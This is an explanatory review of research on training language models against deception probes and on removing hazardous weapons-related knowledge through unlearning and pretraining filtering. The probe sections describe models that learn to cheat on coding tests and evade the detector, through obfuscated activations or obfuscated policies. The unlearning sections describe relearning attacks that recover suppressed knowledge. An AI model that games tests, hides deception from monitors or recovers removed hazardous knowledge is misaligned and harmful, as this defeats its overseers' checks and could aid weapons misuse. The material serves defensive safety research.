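J = r − λd − βK

Here r is the reward for passing the test and d is the penalty from the probe, which reads the activations of the model being trained. K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different texts have drifted from those of the original model. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the probe's penalty, and β, the strength of the limit on drift. The models included Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion.

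### Four kinds of trained model

A low probe score alone can't distinguish an honest model from one that cheats undetected. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also ran the original model over the trained model's text and applied the probe to those activations. Together with the hidden tests, this gave four outcomes:

| Outcome | Program | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
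|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Solves the problem | No alarm | No alarm |
| Blatant deception | Cheats | Alarm | Alarm |
| Obfuscated activations | Cheats | No alarm | Alarm |
| Obfuscated policy | Cheats | No alarm | No alarm |

A policy is a model's way of choosing its outputs. With obfuscated activations, the trained model processes deceptive text differently, so its activations no longer trigger the probe. A model with an obfuscated policy has instead learned to write deceptive text that doesn't trigger the probe even when the original model processes it.

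The training conditions affected how common each outcome was. Obfuscated activations appeared under ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without a detector penalty. Obfuscated policies appeared when the researchers added the penalty. Raising λ and β produced more honest models, and training against the probes reliably produced honest models when β was 0.1.

### Why the penalty changes text and not activations

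The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains this pattern. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes text y. Training changes the weights, which affect both p(y) and the probe's score d(y) for a given text. The gradient of the average score therefore has two terms:

∇E[d] = E[d(y) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇d(y)]

The first term changes how likely the model is to write each text, and the second changes the activations that a given text produces. Policy gradient methods, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, use only the first term because they treat the penalty as a number and don't backpropagate through the detector. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore argue that the penalty gives a model an incentive to change its outputs but no direct incentive to disguise its activations.

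The argument doesn't cover methods that send the gradient back through the probe, because those methods include the second term. It also doesn't mean that activations stay the same, since training a model on any task changes its weights and can accidentally shift the concept's representation.

### What made the models honest

Neither the detector penalty nor the KL limit needs to be enough by itself. As an invented example, suppose a model can respond to an exercise in three ways:

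- An honest attempt passes 60% of the time and gets a probe score of 0.1. The original model makes one in half of its responses.
- An ordinary cheat always passes and gets 0.9. The original model produces one in 10 responses.
- A cheat that the probe misses always passes and gets 0.2. The original model produces one in 10,000 responses.

A model that always responds in one of these ways has a KL divergence of −ln(f), where f is how often the original model did so. The values of J are then:

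| Setting | Honest attempt | Ordinary cheat | Cheat the probe misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no KL limit | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty only (λ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| KL limit only (β = 0.1) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.43 | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The detector penalty makes ordinary cheating score worse than honesty, and the KL limit discourages the model from shifting to text that the original model would hardly ever write. Honesty scores best only when training uses both. The KL limit would help less if the original model already cheated often in ways the detector misses.

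In the experiments, models trained with a high enough λ and β were honest and performed about as well on this task as models trained without the incentive to cheat. *The Obfuscation Atlas* says in its February 2026 abstract that such settings "can" yield honest models, and in its later conference version that they do so "reliably".

#### Detectors that help to label data

Two related studies used a detector only to label training data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulated cheap labellers who prefer convincing lies and expensive ones who prefer the truth. Answers that the detector flagged went to the expensive labellers. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

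If the detector caught a random fraction t of lies, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, and honesty would earn a higher reward once t exceeded one third. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by reinforcement learning gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. This is probably because training favours the lies that the detector misses, so the detector's average catch rate overstates the protection it gives. Models became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies or when the KL limit was strengthened. Training on fixed pairs of answers, which gives a model less chance to explore, kept deception below 25% at realistic catch rates.

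Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues extended this work to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, although they trained the largest only once. False alarms were a bigger problem. When they trained detectors for Qwen models on a different dataset and set them to catch 90% of lies, the detectors flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. The study didn't measure whether the training harmed the models' other abilities.

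#### Rewards for answers that can be checked

Another way to encourage honesty is to change what the task itself pays. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used no detector penalty. In their coding task, a model could call a program correct and collect b points without any check, or report a bug and collect r points if its counterexample worked. If its counterexamples work with probability p, honesty on a buggy program should survive when

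pr > b

For one model, with p = 0.735, the reward for a verified bug must be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked verdict. Across seven conditions, including logic and mathematics tasks, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run above the threshold. But too large a reward for honesty can cause other errors. When the reward for a verified bug was three times the threshold, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

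### Drift that the penalty did not cause

A probe can fail while a model is being trained, even if nobody trains the model against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that after reinforcement learning with no detector penalty, probes applied outside their training domain had an average AUROC of 0.376 across four models, which is worse than guessing. A developer who blamed the detector penalty for such a fall would be addressing the wrong cause.

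The concept is often still readable, but in a different direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) studied the distinction between reasoning and recalling facts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, probes could still read this distinction, but its direction had an average cosine of only about 0.45 with the original one. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Fitting a map between matched activations restored performance in all nine cases, without new labels.

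The amount of drift varies. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a linear probe fitted before training could still detect the truth after a model had learned to bluff through reinforcement learning on one of their logic tasks.

Refitting the probe can correct for a direction that has moved, but Taufeeque and colleagues also describe some of the drift as a change of belief. If a model has come to treat a hard-coded answer as a legitimate solution, it may no longer represent that answer as deceptive, so even a new deception probe may miss it. The developer would then need to look for cheating rather than deception. Correcting for drift won't help with an obfuscated policy, because the original model's activations don't reveal it either. For that, the developer needs labelled examples of the new behaviour or an independent test of the answers.

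#### A refitted probe can also mislead

Jayabahu's reply shows that a probe score below chance doesn't prove that a model has lost or hidden the truth. He trained Gemma 2 9B on a game in which it should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite bit. After training, it lied to the rival every time. He then fitted probes to detect the true bit. On conversations with rivals, a probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006, while one fitted on both kinds scored 1.000.

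With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training examples can't show which one a probe has learned to detect. With rivals, they are opposites, so a probe that detects the planned answer ranks almost every case backwards. The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had more examples as well as better ones. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu does not dispute or reproduce the results of Taufeeque and colleagues.

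The same problem affects refitting a deception probe. For one prompt given to a Llama model, a probe that Jayabahu refitted on honest conversations scored 0.080 on deceptive ones, while an older probe scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on new honest conversations. A developer who refits a probe therefore needs examples of deception from the current model, because success on honest examples is no evidence that the new probe detects deception.

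### Updating the detector during training

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment of Taufeeque and colleagues exactly, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar one. Its method passes the gradient through the probe, so training acts directly on the activations. In tests on harmful requests, a fixed probe soon stopped flagging the model's answers, even though the model still complied. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together past the probe's threshold, so a new probe could still tell them apart.

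Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of detector. Scores for general ability stayed close to those of the original model. The gains in honesty are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 100 test prompts to select the best training step.

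Training on the model's internals did not make them unreadable in this experiment. Critics worry that it will, which would leave developers with no independent check. New linear probes trained on the finished models detected dishonesty with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. But training for honesty lasted only 30 steps, and longer training against a probe that keeps changing could have a different effect. The same method also damaged the models in the experiments on harmful requests, where they rarely refused and often produced disrupted text.

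Another option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so that changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method to reduce false factual claims by Gemma 3 12B. Their complete system, which also detects and corrects errors while the model writes, made 58% fewer such claims, but the trained model alone accounted for only 10 points of that reduction. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so they were still usable for monitoring. However, a frozen copy does not protect against an obfuscated policy.

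### How far the results reach

Taufeeque and colleagues tested models that were large enough to be useful but much smaller than the largest current ones, mainly in one environment. In a different task, a model could find it easier to discover ways to cheat undetected, or honest work could be harder to reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to evade even highly accurate monitors in a different coding environment. Better-designed monitors cut reward hacking from 70–100% to zero in two other settings, medical chat and biographies. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore not enough to predict the result.

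The coding task also has a known right answer, so the hidden tests could expose a cheating program even when the probe gave no alarm on either the trained or the original model. There may be no such test for business strategy advice or a model's account of its own goals, and a developer could mistake an obfuscated policy for an honest model.

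## Removing hazardous knowledge after training

Developers usually rely on refusal to stop models from helping with weapons, but refusal leaves the knowledge in the weights for anyone who gets around it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. It takes far less compute than filtering hazardous texts out of the training data, which requires training the model again from the start. Developers can test a model's knowledge of pathogens by asking questions with known answers, but they can't check the model's account of its own goals this way. Even for pathogens, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

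### The WMDP test

Much of this research uses a test and a method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The conference version of the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, which cost more than $200,000.

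A public list of the most dangerous facts would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge close to those facts, such as earlier steps in the same research or components of a cyberweapon. Experts then removed any question they considered sensitive. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A high score is less informative, because a model can know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

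### How RMU works

The method is called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It trains the model on two sets of text. The forget set contains biology papers and passages about offensive computer security, and the retain set contains Wikipedia articles. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, although the biology papers include ones that the question writers had used. The steps are:

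1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Choose a random vector u of length one, and use the same u throughout.
3. For each token t of hazardous text, measure how far the activation h(t) at layer ℓ is from a large multiple of u. The forget loss is the average of ‖h(t) − cu‖², where c sets the size of the target.
4. For each token of ordinary text, measure how far the activation has moved from its value h₀(t) in the frozen copy. The retain loss is the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².
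5. Change the weights to reduce the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

Li and colleagues found that it was enough to change the MLP weights in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. For Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, ℓ was 7.

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target cu is (6, 8). A token about one virus might have the activation (1, −2) and a token about another virus (2, 1). Training moves both towards (6, 8), which removes the difference that later layers need to give different answers. The target has nothing to do with biology. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, but random vectors worked just as well, because the effect came from making the activations too large for later layers to process properly.

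RMU therefore does something similar to steering, but only on hazardous text, and it stores the change in the weights, so any copy of the model includes the change.

### Scores and damage in nearby subjects

The table gives accuracy before and after RMU for three open models. The last five rows come from MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
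| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| All of MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
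| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

This was a strong result for 2024. Among three rival methods, the one that lowered Zephyr's biology score the most still left it at 43.8%, while cutting the MMLU score to 51.2%. But RMU removed introductory virology from Zephyr and Yi about as thoroughly as it removed the hazardous material. The overall MMLU score fell by only 1 or 2 points, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

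Removing one subject lowered accuracy on another more when the two were closely related. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove law from Zephyr, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

The retain set is partly responsible, since its Wikipedia articles cover all sorts of subjects and do little to specify which virology RMU should keep. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but left them out because RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. The model could relearn the unwanted knowledge from similar texts, so protecting ordinary virology conflicted directly with removing the hazardous kind.

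To limit the effects of this damage, Li and colleagues suggested giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm.

### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the unlearned models' activations to pick the right answers to WMDP questions. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as evidence that RMU had done more than mask the knowledge. But they acknowledged that a method that changes three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Zephyr has 32 layers, so any facts stored in the other 29 were still in the weights. The probes couldn't find them because the activations reaching those layers were scrambled.

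Further training on security texts restored much of the lost accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. This is a serious weakness for a model whose weights are public, but less so for one that people can use only through the developer's servers. The recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge had stayed in the model, since the texts could have taught it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates these possibilities. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would be if the true answer had been the other year. In symbols,

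I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, and split them at random into a large set T and a small set V.
2. Unlearn all of them.
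3. Train the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

The test only works if the facts are independent of each other. Knowing the years of 600 events doesn't reveal the year of another one, so a model without the facts in V should still be guessing after step 3. If a model's accuracy on V rises well above chance, the facts must have been in the weights. This wouldn't follow with related facts, because two questions about the same virus can share an answer. Deeb and Roger therefore made a reduced version of WMDP without such overlaps. They also checked the reasoning on invented birthdays. A model with no earlier training on them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

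This also avoids having to decide what relearning speed is suspicious, as researchers must when they measure how fast a model relearns, because the right comparison here is chance.

#### How much came back

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One method trains the model to give the forget texts a lower probability, and the other trains it on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and the reduced WMDP. They summarized the outcome as

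recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

The recovery rate for knowledge from the model's original training was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

Dividing the recovered accuracy by the original accuracy somewhat overstates recovery, because a model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 57%, which is about 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there.

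Stronger unlearning erased the model's general knowledge without removing the knowledge it targeted. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, training on T still restored high accuracy on the dates.

Łucki and colleagues reported in the same year that most of the lost accuracy returned after very little training on unrelated material.

#### What the test can miss

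Results differed for facts that the model had learned only recently. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Several popular benchmarks use invented facts of this kind so that researchers can be sure where the model learned them. Good results on these benchmarks may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, which is what a developer needs to remove.

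High accuracy on V shows that knowledge survived unlearning, but low accuracy could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that training on T failed to recover it. Training on T reveals the facts in V only if the same change was hiding both. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T would restore the facts in T and leave those in V hidden.

Deeb and Roger looked for this weakness by building a model that was certain to contain hidden facts. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so that the model would stop giving some people's birthdays but still give other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and training on T quickly raised it to 83%. So the test can detect knowledge that was hidden quite selectively, at least in this artificial case.

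A method that depends on dividing knowledge into independent facts doesn't work for skills such as writing code, which nobody can divide that way. Some of the worrying knowledge in cybersecurity is closer to a skill than to a list of facts.

### Why the knowledge returns

Training a model on one set of unlearned facts can restore another set only if unlearning changed both in a way that a single change can reverse. Researchers have proposed three explanations of what unlearning does to both sets, each with its own remedy.

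#### A shared inhibitor

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that recognizes the forbidden context and suppresses the answer. Since one inhibitor covers all the forbidden facts, training the model on a few of them removes it for the rest. RMU may add an inhibitor of this kind, because it pushes the model's activations on every hazardous text towards the same vector.

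Their remedy creates several inhibitors. With three groups of facts, A, B and C, it has three stages:

1. Unlearn A while preserving B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while preserving C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage has to produce an inhibitor that suppresses A without affecting B or C. Later training the model on B should remove the inhibitors from the second and third stages, which cover B, but not the one from the first. C should then return while A stays suppressed.

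Qian and colleagues first tested layered unlearning on a toy problem of classifying points in a plane, with two groups to unlearn, A and B. Training on B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning did not protect B, since training on A restored accuracy on B to 96%, compared with 93% after ordinary unlearning. In a very small transformer, it protected both groups. Training on either group raised accuracy on the other from about 33% to 51–53%, compared with 76–78% after ordinary unlearning.

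With RMU on Zephyr-7B, training on B restored C but not A, as the theory predicts. This fairly strongly supports the idea of an inhibitor, because otherwise the order of the stages would not matter. The protection weakened but did not disappear when Qian and colleagues used a different kind of text for the retraining. The protection also depends on which facts somebody already has, and a developer can't choose those.

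#### Similar wording

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that texts on the same subject lose most of their advantage in bringing knowledge back when every set of texts gets the same number of training steps and the best result at any step is counted. For facts about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well. An earlier benchmark called BLUR had reported that related texts were the most effective, but its sets of text had different sizes, so the model received more training on some than on others.

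Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They used a set of invented authors, and made a model forget ten of them. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a date and place of birth. They then trained the model on one of two sets:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born
- questions asking for the full names of different authors

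They measured similarity of wording as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names, even though the first set contains those names. In one comparison, the second set restored them after a few training steps, while the first restored none even after many. However, the second set shares the target's task as well as its wording, because it also trains the model to give a name in reply to a description. The experiment therefore can't show that syntax alone is responsible.

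The remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model can't satisfy the training by suppressing answers to one form of question. Yoon and colleagues report that this consistently reduced recovery of the forgotten facts, sped up forgetting and did less harm to the model's other abilities. However, the model learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's birthday experiments suggest some caution about extending the result to facts from pretraining.

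#### Untouched minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain geometrically why removed knowledge returns. They split activations on the forget set into principal components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, while many minor ones each account for very little. Xiao and colleagues think the minor components carry what is specific to individual facts.

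Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. To see how much of this further training undid, they calculated a recovery ratio for each one. If unlearning moves the activations by 10 along a component and retraining moves them 9 back, the ratio is 0.9. Dominant components often had ratios above 0.9, while minor ones recovered much less. A simplified, linear model of training predicts this:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−a·σ²·n)

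Here σ² is the variance along the component, n is the number of retraining steps, and a is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has undone 95% of the change along the higher-variance component, it has undone only about 3% of the change along the other.

The remedy, minor component unlearning, subtracts the mean direction and the top few principal components from each activation before calculating the unlearning loss. Changes along those directions then no longer reduce the loss, so training has to work through the others. Xiao and colleagues tried it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a method that pushes each MLP output towards a right angle with its original value. They also combined it with an existing technique called CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradient before each change to the weights. The table shows accuracy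 on V after training on T, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning or retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU + minor components | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5% | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| RMU + both | 43.3% | 39.5% | 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
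| MLP Breaking + minor components | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Accuracy in the last row is close to chance, a large improvement on the methods of 2024, but most of that improvement comes from CIR and MLP Breaking. Used alone, the new remedy lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions after retraining by only about 1 to 4 points. Added to CIR and MLP Breaking, it lowered accuracy by another 3 to 9 points.

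Xiao and colleagues put more weight on the gap between accuracy before and after retraining, which makes the gain look larger. On the cybersecurity questions, the remedy cut this gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that cut came from a higher score before retraining, 25.9% instead of 20.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the difference between these two scores doesn't show that either model had forgotten more or knew more in any useful sense. The gap is a poor measure when scores are this close to chance.

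The evidence for the mechanism is better on cybersecurity than on biology. On the cybersecurity questions, removing the top components gave an accuracy of 31% to 33%, whether the researchers removed two or 32. Removing the same number of middle or random components gave about 37%, no better than CIR without any removal. On biology, removing two components left accuracy at 36.7%, worse than removing none, while removing four left it at 24.3%. The 3.3-point gain in the table is small compared with that 12.4-point difference.

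The side effects were also smaller. Plain RMU cut this model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8% when it removed cybersecurity knowledge and to 45.5% when it removed biology knowledge, far more than in the 2024 experiments. With MLP Breaking and both additions, the score stayed at about 64.6%. But these are overall scores, so they could hide a loss in virology, as the 2024 scores did.

#### Shared suppression and the limits of the test

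The three explanations may well describe the same thing. A change that affects many facts at once would act as a shared inhibitor. It would probably lie along dominant components, because different facts share those directions, and similarly worded questions would probably all trigger it. Nobody seems to have compared the remedies directly.

The remedies all make unlearning less uniform, by using separate inhibitors, varied wording, or directions specific to individual facts. Deeb and Roger's test can miss hidden knowledge when unlearning isn't uniform. According to Qian and colleagues, layered unlearning leaves A in the weights, suppressed by an inhibitor that training on B doesn't affect. Minor component unlearning could be doing the same for each fact separately. A score near chance after retraining is therefore better evidence that the model is protected against that kind of retraining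 than that the knowledge has been removed.

That protection may be enough for some purposes. Deeb and Roger point out that safety doesn't require removing information if it is hard enough to access. But people may still be able to recover hidden knowledge in ways that nobody has tested, and Xiao and colleagues leave recovery through prompts to future work.

### Whether knowledge sits in a few places

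If the weights held a piece of knowledge in a few identifiable places, a developer could change only those and avoid much of the damage. Researchers disagree about whether this works.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, make a recent case for localization. They fine-tune a small adapter on the task they want to remove and another on material they want to keep. This gives a weight change T_ℓ for the unwanted task at each layer. They break that change down into a few directions, discard whatever overlaps with the material to be kept, and subtract the rest from the model's weights. To choose layers, they measure each layer's share of the total change:

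E_ℓ = ‖T_ℓ‖ / Σⱼ‖Tⱼ‖

The localized version edits only the layers whose share is above average. Lizzo and Heck tested both versions on removing arithmetic from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model while keeping its score on MATH, a related set of mathematics problems:

| Method | Arithmetic | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.5% | 50.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 8.4% | 22.5% |
| QR-Erase, all layers | 81.3% | 47.5% |
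| QR-Erase, selected layers | 20.3% | 48.1% |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget texts less likely, removed more arithmetic than the localized edit but also cut the MATH score by more than half. The localized edit struck a much better balance between removing arithmetic and preserving the MATH score.

Lizzo and Heck conclude that knowledge of the task is concentrated in a small set of layers. That would explain why editing fewer layers does less damage, but not why it removes so much more arithmetic. Editing all layers includes the same subtractions in the selected ones, so the additional subtractions must have restored arithmetic, perhaps by cancelling part of what the others did. The layers therefore do not act independently. The measure also shows where fine-tuning changes the weights most, which may not be where the ability is stored in the original model. Localization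 helped much less with facts about the invented authors, which are closer to hazardous knowledge than arithmetic is. There, both versions met the benchmark's standard for forgetting and differed only slightly in general ability.

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer by restoring activations doesn't predict which layer is best to edit. This is probably because an edit can override a fact by writing something else into the residual stream at many points before the layers that read the fact. Changing a fact by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

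#### Maps that go out of date

Even an accurate map of a model may become outdated once training begins. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. At intervals during fine-tuning, the study identified the circuit for a task, meaning the small set of components and connections most responsible for performing it. It measured how far the circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the importance of every connection. Circuits moved considerably, even for tasks the model had already mastered. The attention parts moved much more than the MLP parts, where much factual knowledge seems to be stored.

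They then compared updating every component, updating only the 800 that the initial map identified as important, and updating 800 chosen at random. In the arithmetic task, both restricted versions did better than updating everything, but using the map was not substantially better than choosing at random. The benefit seems to have come from changing fewer components, regardless of which ones. A map made from a model that had already gone through the training did much better, but a developer could only make one after doing the training.

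For hazardous knowledge the result was a little more favourable. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison while unlearning the WMDP biology questions:

| Components updated | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Accuracy on science questions to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Random selection | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Selected by the map | 26.4% | 45.7% |

The map beat random selection by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. Chen and colleagues call the success of such methods an illusion because it depends on choosing tasks whose circuits happen to change slowly. Removing facts about pathogens is such a task, so the map may be of some use to a developer who wants to do that. But a gain of 2 points is small given the effort of making the map, and these accuracies don't show whether it helped to remove knowledge or only to hide it.

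#### Sparse autoencoder features

A developer can also look for knowledge in features instead of layers. A sparse autoencoder might provide a feature that responds to texts about viruses, which the developer could then suppress. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this in 2024 on the WMDP biology questions with two small Gemma models. Setting the features to zero did little, so they set them to negative values. Suppressing a single feature could remove the answers to some questions with little damage outside biology. Removing more of the knowledge required suppressing several features at once, which had side effects as large as RMU's or larger.

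In 2025, Muhamed and colleagues proposed a more selective version that suppresses the features only when a text activates them strongly enough. This spares unrelated texts, but an ordinary virology question could activate the same features as a dangerous one. Both methods change only the model's activations, so the knowledge stays in the weights.

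## Keeping hazardous knowledge out, or in one place, during pretraining

To remove hazardous knowledge by unlearning, a developer has to find it after ordinary training has spread it through the weights, and most of the knowledge hidden this way comes back after further training. The developer can avoid that search by acting during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The developer can leave hazardous texts out of the collection, or make the model store what it learns from them in a part that is easy to delete.

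### Leaving documents out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for texts related to biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. The filter searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which clears about 92% of the collection with little compute. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the model.

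They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. In practice, the filtering relied mostly on the word search. Both filtered versions dropped every document it flagged from the main training data, 8.4% of the total. Only one version used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged, and it did so only in a short final phase of training.

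Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models performed at chance on it. Filtering hardly changed scores on common-sense tests or on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology.

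The effect on ordinary virology is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology only with high school and college biology questions, because they thought virology overlapped too much with the WMDP questions. Unlearning with RMU did some of its worst damage in virology, so there could be a similar loss here despite the good general scores.

The filtered models resisted relearning far better than models treated after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to make its activations on hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models'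 hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent, since Wikipedia articles can bring back hidden knowledge but can hardly teach details of pathogens.

Even so, 10,000 steps is not much for a determined group. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if suitable texts were available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be harder to get than the computing, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce.

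A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the help of a paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no model withstood further training combined with the abstracts. If people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer could make use of this weakness by giving approved researchers a database of sensitive papers and withholding it from everyone else.

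### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text to remove a few hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to keep, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

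To label tokens, they took 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder and marked the tokens that activated them strongly. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, because running the autoencoder over the whole collection would have taken too much compute. They tried two kinds of filtering. With loss masking, the model still receives medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

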